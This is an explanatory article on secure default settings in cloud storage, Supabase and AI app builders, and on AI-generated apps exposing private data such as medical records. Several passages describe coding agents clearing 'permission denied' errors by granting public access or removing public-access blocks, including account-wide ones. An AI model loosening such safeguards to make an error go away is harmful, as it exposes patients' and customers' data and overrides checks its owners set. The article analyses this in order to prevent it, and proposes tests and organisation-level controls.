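Now suppose the model adds a bucket policy that lets everyone read the files, so that the scans appear in the browser. In 2022 AWS would have accepted the policy, and the scans would have been public. Today AWS rejects it with a "403 Access Denied" error because of the block, as AWS's *Heads-Up* on the 2023 change explains. The scans become public only if the code removes the block first.

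| What the generated code contains | Result under the old default | Result under the new default |
|---|---|---|
| A bucket and nothing about access | Private | Private |
| A bucket with a public policy | Anyone can read the files | AWS rejects the policy, files stay private |
| A bucket with a public policy, and the block removed | Anyone can read the files | Anyone can read the files |
| A table and nothing about access | Anyone can read and change it | Closed |
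| A table with read access granted to `anon`, no row-level security | Anyone can read and change it | Anyone can read it |

The first and fourth rows contain the same omission, but the new defaults change only the fourth. S3's new default helps when the author has taken only some of the steps to make data public, or when somebody later adds a public policy by mistake. Supabase's new default protects against the omission itself, and that omission probably exposed Moltbook's data.

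In the last row, the same code is less safe under the old default because a grant adds to the permissions a role already has. Under the old default, `anon` could already change and delete rows, whereas under the new one it gets only what the grant lists.

### When the tool brings its own default

A cloud provider's default applies only if the request it receives omits the setting. Tools such as Terraform sometimes add their own value when the code doesn't specify one.

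Microsoft said its new default would cover storage accounts created with Terraform. But the Terraform plug-in for Azure has a setting called `allow_nested_items_to_be_public`, with a documented default of `true`. If the plug-in sends that value, Azure receives an explicit request to allow public containers and does not apply its safer default.

A user's bug report, *avd-azu-0012 not being picked up on Azure Storage Account until after deployment*, appears to show this. A security scanner did not flag the setting before deployment, but it was `true` once the account existed. The user thought Azure had added the value, but it could also have come from the plug-in's default. The containers in such an account stay private until somebody makes them public, so the customer has lost a safeguard but has not yet exposed data.

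An S3 public access block written without its four settings probably has a similar effect, so a model with partial knowledge of a security measure can produce a less protected bucket than a model with no knowledge of it.

### What stays open

The new defaults apply only to new resources. A bucket opened in 2019 stays open, and so does a Supabase table from before the change. This is deliberate, because closing existing tables would break working apps. Supabase had this problem on a small scale when it turned off GraphQL in projects that seemed not to use it. It mistakenly included some projects that did, and had to apologise.

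Supabase does help owners find older tables. Its Security Advisor, an automatic check in the dashboard, lists tables worth reviewing, and one line closes a table to browsers:

```
revoke all on table public.patients
  from anon, authenticated, service_role;
```

The owner has to know the list exists, though, and someone who built an app by chatting with an AI may never open the dashboard. The line also blocks logged-in users and any server code that uses the secret key through the same interface, so it suits only tables that neither needs to access that way.

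The changed setting does not affect apps that connect to the database directly from their own server, or tables that an owner has placed outside the standard part of the database. Most of the access-control faults that Deng and colleagues found were in server-side code, where a missing check has the same effect as before.

Code can also explicitly override the new defaults. AWS's `DeletePublicAccessBlock` command removes the block from a bucket, and Azure and Supabase have equivalents. A public website may need this, but a model that has learned the steps from a website tutorial might also apply them to a bucket of medical scans. The default would not prevent this, because overriding it takes only a line or two of code.

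The new defaults reduce the risk from models trained on older examples. A model that learned Supabase before April 2026 writes no grant for a new table, because the older examples didn't need one. The same code used to expose the table but now produces an error. An old S3 example that opens a bucket with a `public-read` access control list (ACL) has no effect on a new bucket, because AWS now disables ACLs by default. Both results are safer than before, unless someone fixes the code carelessly and exposes the data again.

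To make up for models' outdated knowledge, Supabase also advises developers to add the grant step to their AI tool's standing instructions or to install its "agent skill", a set of instructions that a coding agent can load.

### Repairing "permission denied"

The clinic's owner now has an app that shows an error instead of a list of patients. They will probably paste the error into the chat and ask the AI to fix it.

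Supabase's error gives the reason, "permission denied for table", and then a hint with the missing command. For a visitor who isn't logged in, the hint would contain this line:

```
grant select on public.patients to anon;
```

Supabase added the hint so that an agent can "self-correct" instead of leaving a broken app. If the agent only runs the suggested line, the app works, but anyone with the public key can read the diagnoses. The app's next attempt to save a patient will fail because another permission is missing. After granting a few missing permissions this way, the agent will have restored the old default.

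A safe repair takes more work:

```
alter table public.patients add column user_id uuid;
grant select on public.patients to authenticated;
alter table public.patients enable row level security;
create policy "own record" on public.patients
  for select to authenticated
  using (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

The original table had no column linking each record to a patient's login, so the first line adds one. The rest lets logged-in users read only their own records. Somebody must still fill in the new column for existing patients, and staff would need a separate policy.

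In its notice, Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, row-level security and the policies as a unit, and a good agent may well do so. But the error message mentions only the grant. The same grant would be the right fix for a shop's product table, which is meant to be public, so the agent has to work out from the rest of the project whether this data should be public too.

The notice also gives an even broader fix for owners whose apps broke when they adopted the new default early. Its commands restore the old default, including by granting all four permissions on every table in the standard part of the database. Supabase says owners should then close the private tables again, one at a time. An agent that finds these commands while trying to clear the error could open tables unrelated to the error.

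A similar problem arises in S3. When AWS rejects a public policy with "403 Access Denied", the quickest way to clear the error is to remove the setting that blocks public access. For the clinic's scans, a better solution is to keep the bucket private and have the server create a temporary signed link for each patient.

Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) attributes many public resources to the difficulty of writing precise policies. It suggests that teams loosen policies after repeated "access denied" errors, as agents later did. This is Datadog's interpretation, since the company counted the public resources but didn't trace how each one became public.

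The evidence on agents is also indirect. Deng and colleagues found repairs that introduced vulnerabilities, and Agyekum and Santos found corrections that removed protections. Neither study reports how often agents respond to a permission error by giving everyone access, and the code in both was written before or soon after Supabase's new default took effect.

Researchers could test this directly with little effort by giving several agents the broken clinic app, asking them only to fix the error, and then requesting the table using the public key. Repeating the test without the hint in the error message would show whether the suggested command makes a careless repair more likely.

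### Has public storage become rarer?

Datadog's yearly figures from its customers' cloud accounts make it possible to look for an effect of the 2023 changes. Its *State of Cloud Security* (2024) gives the figures for 2023 and 2024, and its 2022 report gives an earlier figure for S3.

| Year | Public S3 buckets | S3 buckets covered by a block | Public Azure containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2% | Not reported | Not reported |
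| 2023 | 1.5% | 73% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1.48% | 79% | 2.6% |

The fall from 2% to 1.5% is weak evidence that AWS's new default had an effect, even though it spans the month of the change. The 2% is rounded, so the true figure could already have been close to 1.5%. The 2022 sample was also much smaller, at just over 600 organisations rather than thousands.

Datadog's definition of a public bucket may have changed too. In 2022 Datadog counted a bucket as public if its policy allowed an action without conditions or its access list gave everyone full control. That definition doesn't mention the block, so it could include buckets that the block kept private. It would miss a bucket with a `public-read` list, which grants only read access.

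Between 2023 and 2024 the public share hardly moved, although the share with a block rose by six points. A rough calculation suggests why both could happen. If every new bucket kept the block and nobody touched the old ones, the blocked share would rise from 73% to 79% once the total number of buckets had grown by about 29%:

(73 + 28.6) ÷ (100 + 28.6) ≈ 0.79

AWS's default could therefore explain the whole rise in blocks, though Datadog also attributes it to wider awareness. But if customers had started with 1,000 buckets, 15 of them public, and added 286 private ones, the public share would have fallen to about 1.17%. A share of 1.48% would instead mean 19 public buckets of the 1,286, four more than at the start.

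These numbers are only an illustration, because the actual set of customers changed over time. They are consistent with most of the new blocks having applied to buckets that would have been private anyway, while people who wanted a public bucket kept making one. This would be expected, since the service's buckets were already private by default.

Azure's result looks more impressive, because the public share of containers almost halved, from about 5% to 2.6%, in the year after Microsoft changed its default. Datadog concludes that secure defaults are "extremely powerful", but the new default probably can't account for the whole drop. Suppose there were 100 containers in 2023, five of them public, and nobody closed or deleted any. For those five to make up 2.6% of the total, customers would have had to add 92 private containers, or 48% of the new total. If the new default explained the whole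 drop, those 92 would all have been in accounts that block public access, so at least 48% of containers would have been in such accounts. Datadog found 42%, including accounts whose owners had turned the block on themselves. Some owners must therefore have closed or deleted public containers, or Datadog's customer base must have changed.

Tafani-Dereeper writes that the adoption of blocks was "plateauing" in 2025. If all new buckets kept the block, its share should have continued to rise, so perhaps some customers were removing it or fewer new buckets were appearing. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) says that AI-assisted development is amplifying familiar misconfigurations, but it no longer gives the share of public buckets, so readers can't check that claim against earlier figures.

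An essay on the security site ramimac.me urges caution with all reports of this kind, because they describe the vendor's customers and may partly measure how well the vendor's product works. A company that pays Datadog to find public buckets is likely to close more of them than one that doesn't. The essay, whose writer has helped review such reports, still calls the 2024 section on storage a good example because it reports how common blocks are as well as the share of buckets that are public.

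Many public buckets are also meant to be public. Tenable, another security vendor, found sensitive data in 9% of publicly accessible cloud storage (ITPro, *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively*, 2025). If that share also held for Datadog's customers, about 0.13% of their S3 buckets (1.48% × 9%), or one in 750, would be public and contain sensitive data. A default could considerably reduce that small group without much changing the overall share of public buckets.

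Comparing resources by age would separate the effect of a default from other causes much better. Datadog has done this for another setting, which protects the credentials of rented servers. In 2024, 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks enforced the protection, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Comparing buckets created before and after April 2023 in the same way would show whether newer ones are less often public. Separating buckets created by people from those created by agents would then show how much the default protects generated code.

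No count yet compares open Supabase databases before and after the change. UpGuard and Crissy Field both published large scans in 2026, but their totals mix older tables with newer ones. Because existing tables keep their grants, the number of open databases could stay the same for years even if the new default works perfectly. A more useful measure would be the share of projects created since the summer of 2026 that have a publicly readable table of personal data, compared with the same share for projects that were equally new a year earlier.

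### Blocks that generated code cannot remove

Since code can override the default on a single bucket, a stronger safeguard has to apply above the bucket level. Cloud Security Alliance's *The data on the danger of publicly exposed S3 buckets* explains that when AWS's account-wide block is on, users can't make any bucket public until an administrator lifts it. If a model's Terraform file removes the bucket-level block from `clinic-uploads` and adds a public policy, the account-wide block still keeps the scans private.

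The account-wide block works only if the code runs without an administrator's permissions. People often give a coding agent their own login, and if that login can change the account's settings, so can the agent. An agent that gets an "access denied" error could then remove the account-wide block as easily as the block on a single bucket.

A company with several AWS accounts can prevent the agent from changing the safeguard by grouping the accounts into an organisation and setting rules at the organisation level. Tafani-Dereeper recommends two types of policy. A service control policy limits what anyone in the member accounts may do, and can stop even an account's administrator from changing the public access block. A resource control policy limits who may reach the accounts' resources, and can block requests from anyone outside the organisation to read files or list buckets.

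The second rule protects the scans even if the first one fails. If an agent removed every block and published a policy that lets everyone read the scans, a stranger who typed a file's address would still get an error, because the organisation's rule overrides the bucket's own settings. The rule would also break a website that serves its images straight from a bucket. Tafani-Dereeper suggests delivering such files through a content delivery network, which keeps copies of public files close to visitors, so that the bucket itself can stay private.

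Few companies seem to use the organisation-wide rules in this way. According to Datadog, 96% of the organisations it studied in 2026 had grouped their AWS accounts, but only 2.3% used service control policies and 0.4% used resource control policies to limit access to known accounts or networks. The 2.3% doesn't show how many protect the public access block, because Datadog's count would not include a policy that only forbids changing the block. These rules also don't apply to an organisation's main account, and 14% of organisations were running servers there, up from 9% a year earlier.

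Azure and Google Cloud have similar controls. SANS Internet Storm Center, a security information service, describes an Azure policy that blocks the creation of a storage account unless public access is off. If a generated file left the setting at Terraform's default of `true`, it would produce an error and the account would not be created. Google Cloud's block on public access works the same way when an administrator applies it to the whole organisation.

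Under Supabase's new default, an agent that can create the `patients` table can still open it to everyone, because in Postgres the role that creates a table owns it and can grant access to it. Since October 2026, Supabase has let all customers restrict an access token to particular projects and permissions. An owner could use this to let an agent work on a test project while a person applies changes to the real one. But an agent that has to create tables in the real database will still need the permission that lets it open them.

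## Who is responsible for a safe setting?

Someone who builds an app with Lovable or Replit may never open the settings of Supabase or Amazon. These tools handle those settings and add their own for who can open the finished app. That setting is separate from the database's access rules, so a private app can still have a database table that is open to the public, although a stranger would have to get the database's address and public key from somewhere other than the app's page.

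### What "Publish" does if nobody changes the settings

Publishing on Lovable takes two clicks, and Lovable tells new users that the defaults "work for most projects". One default is "Visible to anyone with the link". As of March 2026, Lovable's *Can I restrict who can access my published app?* told customers that published apps were public by default. Only Business and Enterprise customers could limit an app to their own workspace, and everyone else had to add a login page to restrict access. Free and Pro customers can now choose "Invite only" and list the people who may visit, but they still have to select this option themselves.

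According to Replit's *Private deployments*, apps start as public in a personal workspace and private in an organisation's workspace. New Netlify projects start as private only on credit-based plans, and only if the team has that setting switched on, according to Netlify's *Project visibility*. It is unclear whether these defaults were introduced before or after May 2026, when RedAccess reported thousands of open apps with sensitive data.

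Base44's default is harder to establish. RedAccess said some of the tools it studied made apps public unless users changed a setting, but Axios does not report which ones. Blake Brodie, a spokesperson for Base44's owner Wix, called disabling the access controls "a deliberate, straightforward action" (PPC Land, 2026), which implies that they are on by default.

The Grok Build apps that Claroc found in November 2026 had the same kind of problem. Grok keeps an app private until its creator publishes it, then offers three choices: "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you". According to KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026), "Anyone with the link" was already selected in the paid account that Claroc tested.

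People who were never sent the link can find Grok apps shared with "Anyone with the link", although the setting's name suggests otherwise. Every Grok app has its own name under `grok.me`, and a browser looking up that name can leave a record in databases that other people can search. Popular AI reports that Claroc identified 43,601 such names without being invited to any of the apps.

| Service | Who can open a newly published app by default |
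|---|---|
| Lovable | Anyone with the link |
| Replit, personal workspace | Anyone |
| Replit, organisation workspace | Only people with access |
| Netlify, credit-based plan with the team setting on | Only the team and people it invites |
| Base44 | Unclear, though Wix implies that access is restricted |
| Grok Build, paid account in Claroc's test | Anyone with the link |
| ChatGPT, shared app in Claroc's test | Only the owner |

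Claroc's numbers also give a rough idea of how often apps that should be private are open. Of the 37,571 apps still online, 1,993 were closed behind a login and 35,578 were open. Claroc estimates that 650 to 800 of the open apps held private data. If every closed app also held private data, 25% to 29% of the apps with private data were open. The true share would be higher if some closed apps held nothing private, and lower if Claroc missed many closed apps, which is quite possible because apps with few visitors leave fewer records.

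### How an app passes a check and still exposes data

Lovable and Replit both scan an app before it goes online. Lovable's automatic checks look for tables without row-level security, rules that give everyone access, packages with known flaws, and tools that AI assistants can use without signing in. These checks should catch an omission like Moltbook's. They cover more than Lovable's first scan in 2025, which, according to Palmer, only checked whether a policy existed.

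These checks do not read the app's own code, so the teaching app could pass them even though its code contained the reversed login check. Lovable also has advanced checks, which read all the code and test, for example, whether the server follows the same ownership rules as the database. These usually run only when someone starts them, or on a schedule that Enterprise customers can set.

A database rule can also be wrong without being absent or fully open:

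```
create policy "read access" on patients
  for select to authenticated using (true);
```

This policy gives access to any logged-in user. That might be correct for a staff directory, but on the clinic's table it lets anyone who registers read every diagnosis. A strict check would flag both tables, and a lenient one would pass both.

Some exposed data was never in a database. One of the Grok apps, a timesheet, had 18 passwords in the code it sent to each visitor's browser. A scanner can search for text that looks like a password, but confidential figures written into the page of a sales dashboard may not look like a mistake.

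Automatic checks can also run too late. When a Lovable user accepts changes they have tried out in a draft, those to the database's structure, file storage and server functions take effect in the live app immediately, while those to the pages wait until the user publishes again. Lovable runs its automatic checks when the publish dialog opens, so a change could expose a database table in the live app before the next check.

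Users can also ignore the result, since by default findings do not stop a Lovable app from going online. If an app on Lovable's built-in backend has a critical finding, a dialog gives the user the option to review it, have Lovable try to fix it, or "Publish anyway". For customers who have connected their own Supabase account, the warning seems to be a single line in the publish dialog. Replit's *Project security center* describes a switch that controls whether a critical finding blocks publication.

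A test of the running app would catch more, because it can send the same requests a stranger could. Replit's *Agent security scans* recommends the company's separate "Level 3" test, since the ordinary scan reads only source code. Lovable offers test attacks on the live app through the security company Aikido, which charges for them. Even this kind of test can only show that strangers can read a table, so somebody still has to decide whether they should be able to.

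### The case for leaving it to the creator

The best argument for the companies' position is that only the creator knows what an app is for. Most of the Grok apps were games, calculators and landing pages that anyone was welcome to open. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that "public apps being accessible on the internet is expected behavior" and that users can change the setting with one click. Lovable's spokesperson said the company provides tools for building securely, but that configuration is "ultimately the creator's responsibility".

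The companies complained that RedAccess had given them too few details, and they also had reason to question its evidence. Wix said that anyone can easily make an app with fake data that looks real. Joel Margolis, a security researcher not involved in the study, agreed that such data may be a placeholder or a test, but he thought the underlying problem was real and widespread.

But the argument assumes that the creators chose to make their apps public. RedAccess showed WIRED messages from Base44 users who thanked it for the warning and then secured their apps or took them offline. People who had meant to publish their data are unlikely to have done that. However, RedAccess selected these messages, and Base44 says the owners of two other apps had deliberately made them public, so some apps were probably public on purpose and others by accident.

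Even the word "public" has confused people. When Lovable's interface exposed customers' projects in April 2026, the company said that its documentation had not made clear what "public" implied. Here "public" referred to a project's code and chat history, while a separate setting controls who can visit the published app. According to Lovable's *Project visibility*, the company removed the option of public projects two days after the exposure became known. It could instead have kept the option and explained it better.

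Lovable also promised customers in April 2025 that it would keep their apps secure "even if you don't know anything about security", according to posts quoted in Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck*. The same posts warned that a badly configured Supabase database can expose data, and suggested a human review for sensitive data. Still, it is hard to hold customers responsible for getting an access rule wrong if the company sold them the app builder on the grounds that they needn't know about such rules.

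### The case against open defaults

Dor Zvi, RedAccess's chief executive, told Axios, "I don't think it's feasible to educate the whole world around security," and gave the example of his own mother, who builds apps with Lovable. He compares the current exposures to the S3 exposures of the 2010s, which many people in the security industry blamed partly on Amazon's confusing settings. PPC Land similarly argues that when thousands of users make the same mistake, the default setting is part of the explanation.

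The companies already use stricter defaults for some customers. Replit starts an organisation's apps as private and an individual's as public. Lovable blocks the publication of apps with critical findings in new Enterprise workspaces but leaves the block off elsewhere. SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok, says that its employees' accounts start at "Only you". A reasonable explanation is that businesses mostly build internal tools, while individuals build more websites for the public. But this also gives the least protection to the people least likely to have a security department.

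Apps made by SpaceXSI's own staff complicate both sides' arguments. Claroc found 24 open apps made by employees of SpaceXSI and X, including a confidential advertising proposal to a US federal agency. If those accounts started at "Only you", the employees must have changed the setting, perhaps because sending a link is quicker than inviting colleagues one by one. Alternatively, they may have used personal accounts or built the apps before the stricter default existed. SpaceXSI took the 24 apps down, but as of 12 November there was no report that it had changed the default for customers.

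A private default would at least make exposure depend on something the user did. It would not fix the database rules behind an app that is meant to be public, such as a clinic's booking site with an open `patients` table. Most exposures on Supabase come from open database rules in public apps like this.

### A model that protects data without being asked

The third view is that the model should deal with the problem as it writes the app. Margolis says these tools "do what you ask them to do" and won't go out of their way to build securely unless somebody asks. The model could do more, because it processes the user's description and writes the table, where a column name such as `diagnosis` indicates sensitive data. Earlier experiments suggest that good models are often able to add the right protection but leave it out.

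When a model can't infer who should have access, it could prompt the user to say who should be able to read the records. A doctor with no technical knowledge can answer that, and the answer supplies the fact that a scanner lacks.

A test by Claroc shows why this might not be enough. Claroc had Grok build a customer list for a sales team of four, using made-up data. Grok added a Google login rather than leaving the list open to everyone, so it had evidently responded to the hint. But the app added any visitor with a Google account to the team before checking whether they belonged to it, so a stranger could read, change and delete the customer records. In a second test app, a contact list, visitors could add records without logging in.

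Two apps are weak evidence of how often this happens, and another model might have done better. But a user who had answered the question perfectly would still have got an unsafe app. Asking too often is also a problem, because people who face a question about every table will soon accept whatever the model suggests. And a model can't pay compensation or answer to a regulator. If it should have asked and didn't, somebody has to decide whether to blame the company that trained it, the app builder that wrote its instructions, or the user who accepted the result.

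### Who knows, who can prevent it, and who gets hurt

Although the creator knows what data the app holds, the company behind the app builder knows how such data usually leaks. Lovable has known about missing row-level security since at least March 2025, when Palmer found it in Linkable. It often knows about problems in the particular app too, because its own check has just counted the critical findings. A creator who has never heard of row-level security learns of the danger only if the app builder explains it well.

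Prevention also takes much less effort for the builder. The Grok figures give a rough idea of how much work a private default would add. About 34,800 apps without private data were open, and if all their owners wanted them public, each would have to click once more. The 650 to 800 apps with private data, including one that listed more than 3,500 employees of a hospital group, would start out closed. That is between 43 and 54 extra clicks for each app protected, assuming its owner leaves the setting alone.

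Closing the database is more work because the app must still function. The builder can reuse a good template or check across millions of projects, while each creator would have to learn the subject from scratch. However, only the creator can say who should see which data.

Most of the harm falls on people who had no part in choosing the tool, such as the intensive care patient in the Grok app and the patients of a children's care facility whose conversations RedAccess found. The creator may lose customers, and the builder may get bad press. Because neither suffers the full harm, both are likely to spend too little on preventing it, which is the usual reason for having a legal duty.

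By these tests, the companies' case is weakest when a beginner can't see the default setting and strongest when a creator saw a clear warning and published anyway. It would be reasonable to expect the builder to keep access closed by default and ask about it in plain language, and the creator to answer honestly.

### What the law requires

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The clinic is the controller for the clinic app, even if the clinic's owner has never seen the database. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. Article 25 requires the controller to ensure that, by default, personal data does not become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention.

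If strangers could read the data, the clinic may have to report the exposure. Article 33 requires a controller to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Cornelißen advises owners of open Lovable apps to have a data protection officer assess whether this applies. If the risk to people is high, as it often would be with medical records, Article 34 requires the controller to tell those affected too. A controller that fails in any of these duties can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

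An app builder that stores data on a customer's behalf is usually a "processor". It has its own duty under Article 32 to keep the data secure, and it must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. Terms of service that make the customer responsible do not cancel these duties. But Article 25 binds only controllers. The GDPR's preamble says only that software makers should be encouraged to take data protection into account.

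The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to give products with digital elements a secure default configuration from 11 December 2027. It has required them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026.

Much of this may not apply to hosted app builders. The Act covers hardware and software that a company places on the market, and cloud services mainly where such a product needs them to work. A builder used entirely in the browser may well fall outside it. If the same company also offers a phone app, its servers might come under the Act as part of that product. A customer who sells a downloadable app made with an AI tool could count as its manufacturer, which would put the duty on the person who knows least about it.

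Official guidance places the burden more clearly on software makers. In *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, a voluntary 2023 document, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from several other countries asked software makers to deliver products that are safe without extra configuration. They also proposed replacing "hardening guides", which list what customers should lock, with "loosening guides", which explain the risk of opening something. An app builder that followed this advice would start every app at "Invite only" and explain what changes when the user picks "Public".

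AI laws do not settle the question either. The Next Web points out that the EU's AI Act, California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no specific rules on the security of code that models write for users.

For hosted builders, the hardest question is who is responsible when a customer sees a security warning and clicks "Publish anyway". If the host, as processor, scans the customer's database and finds a table of patients open to everyone, it knows more about the fault than the customer does. A regulator could decide that security "appropriate to the risk" obliges the host to keep that table closed until someone confirms what it contains. It could instead decide that the customer saw the warning and instructed the host to publish. Under the GDPR, a processor must normally follow the controller's instructions, but it must also tell the controller if it thinks an instruction breaks the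 law. A line reading "1 critical finding" may not meet that duty.
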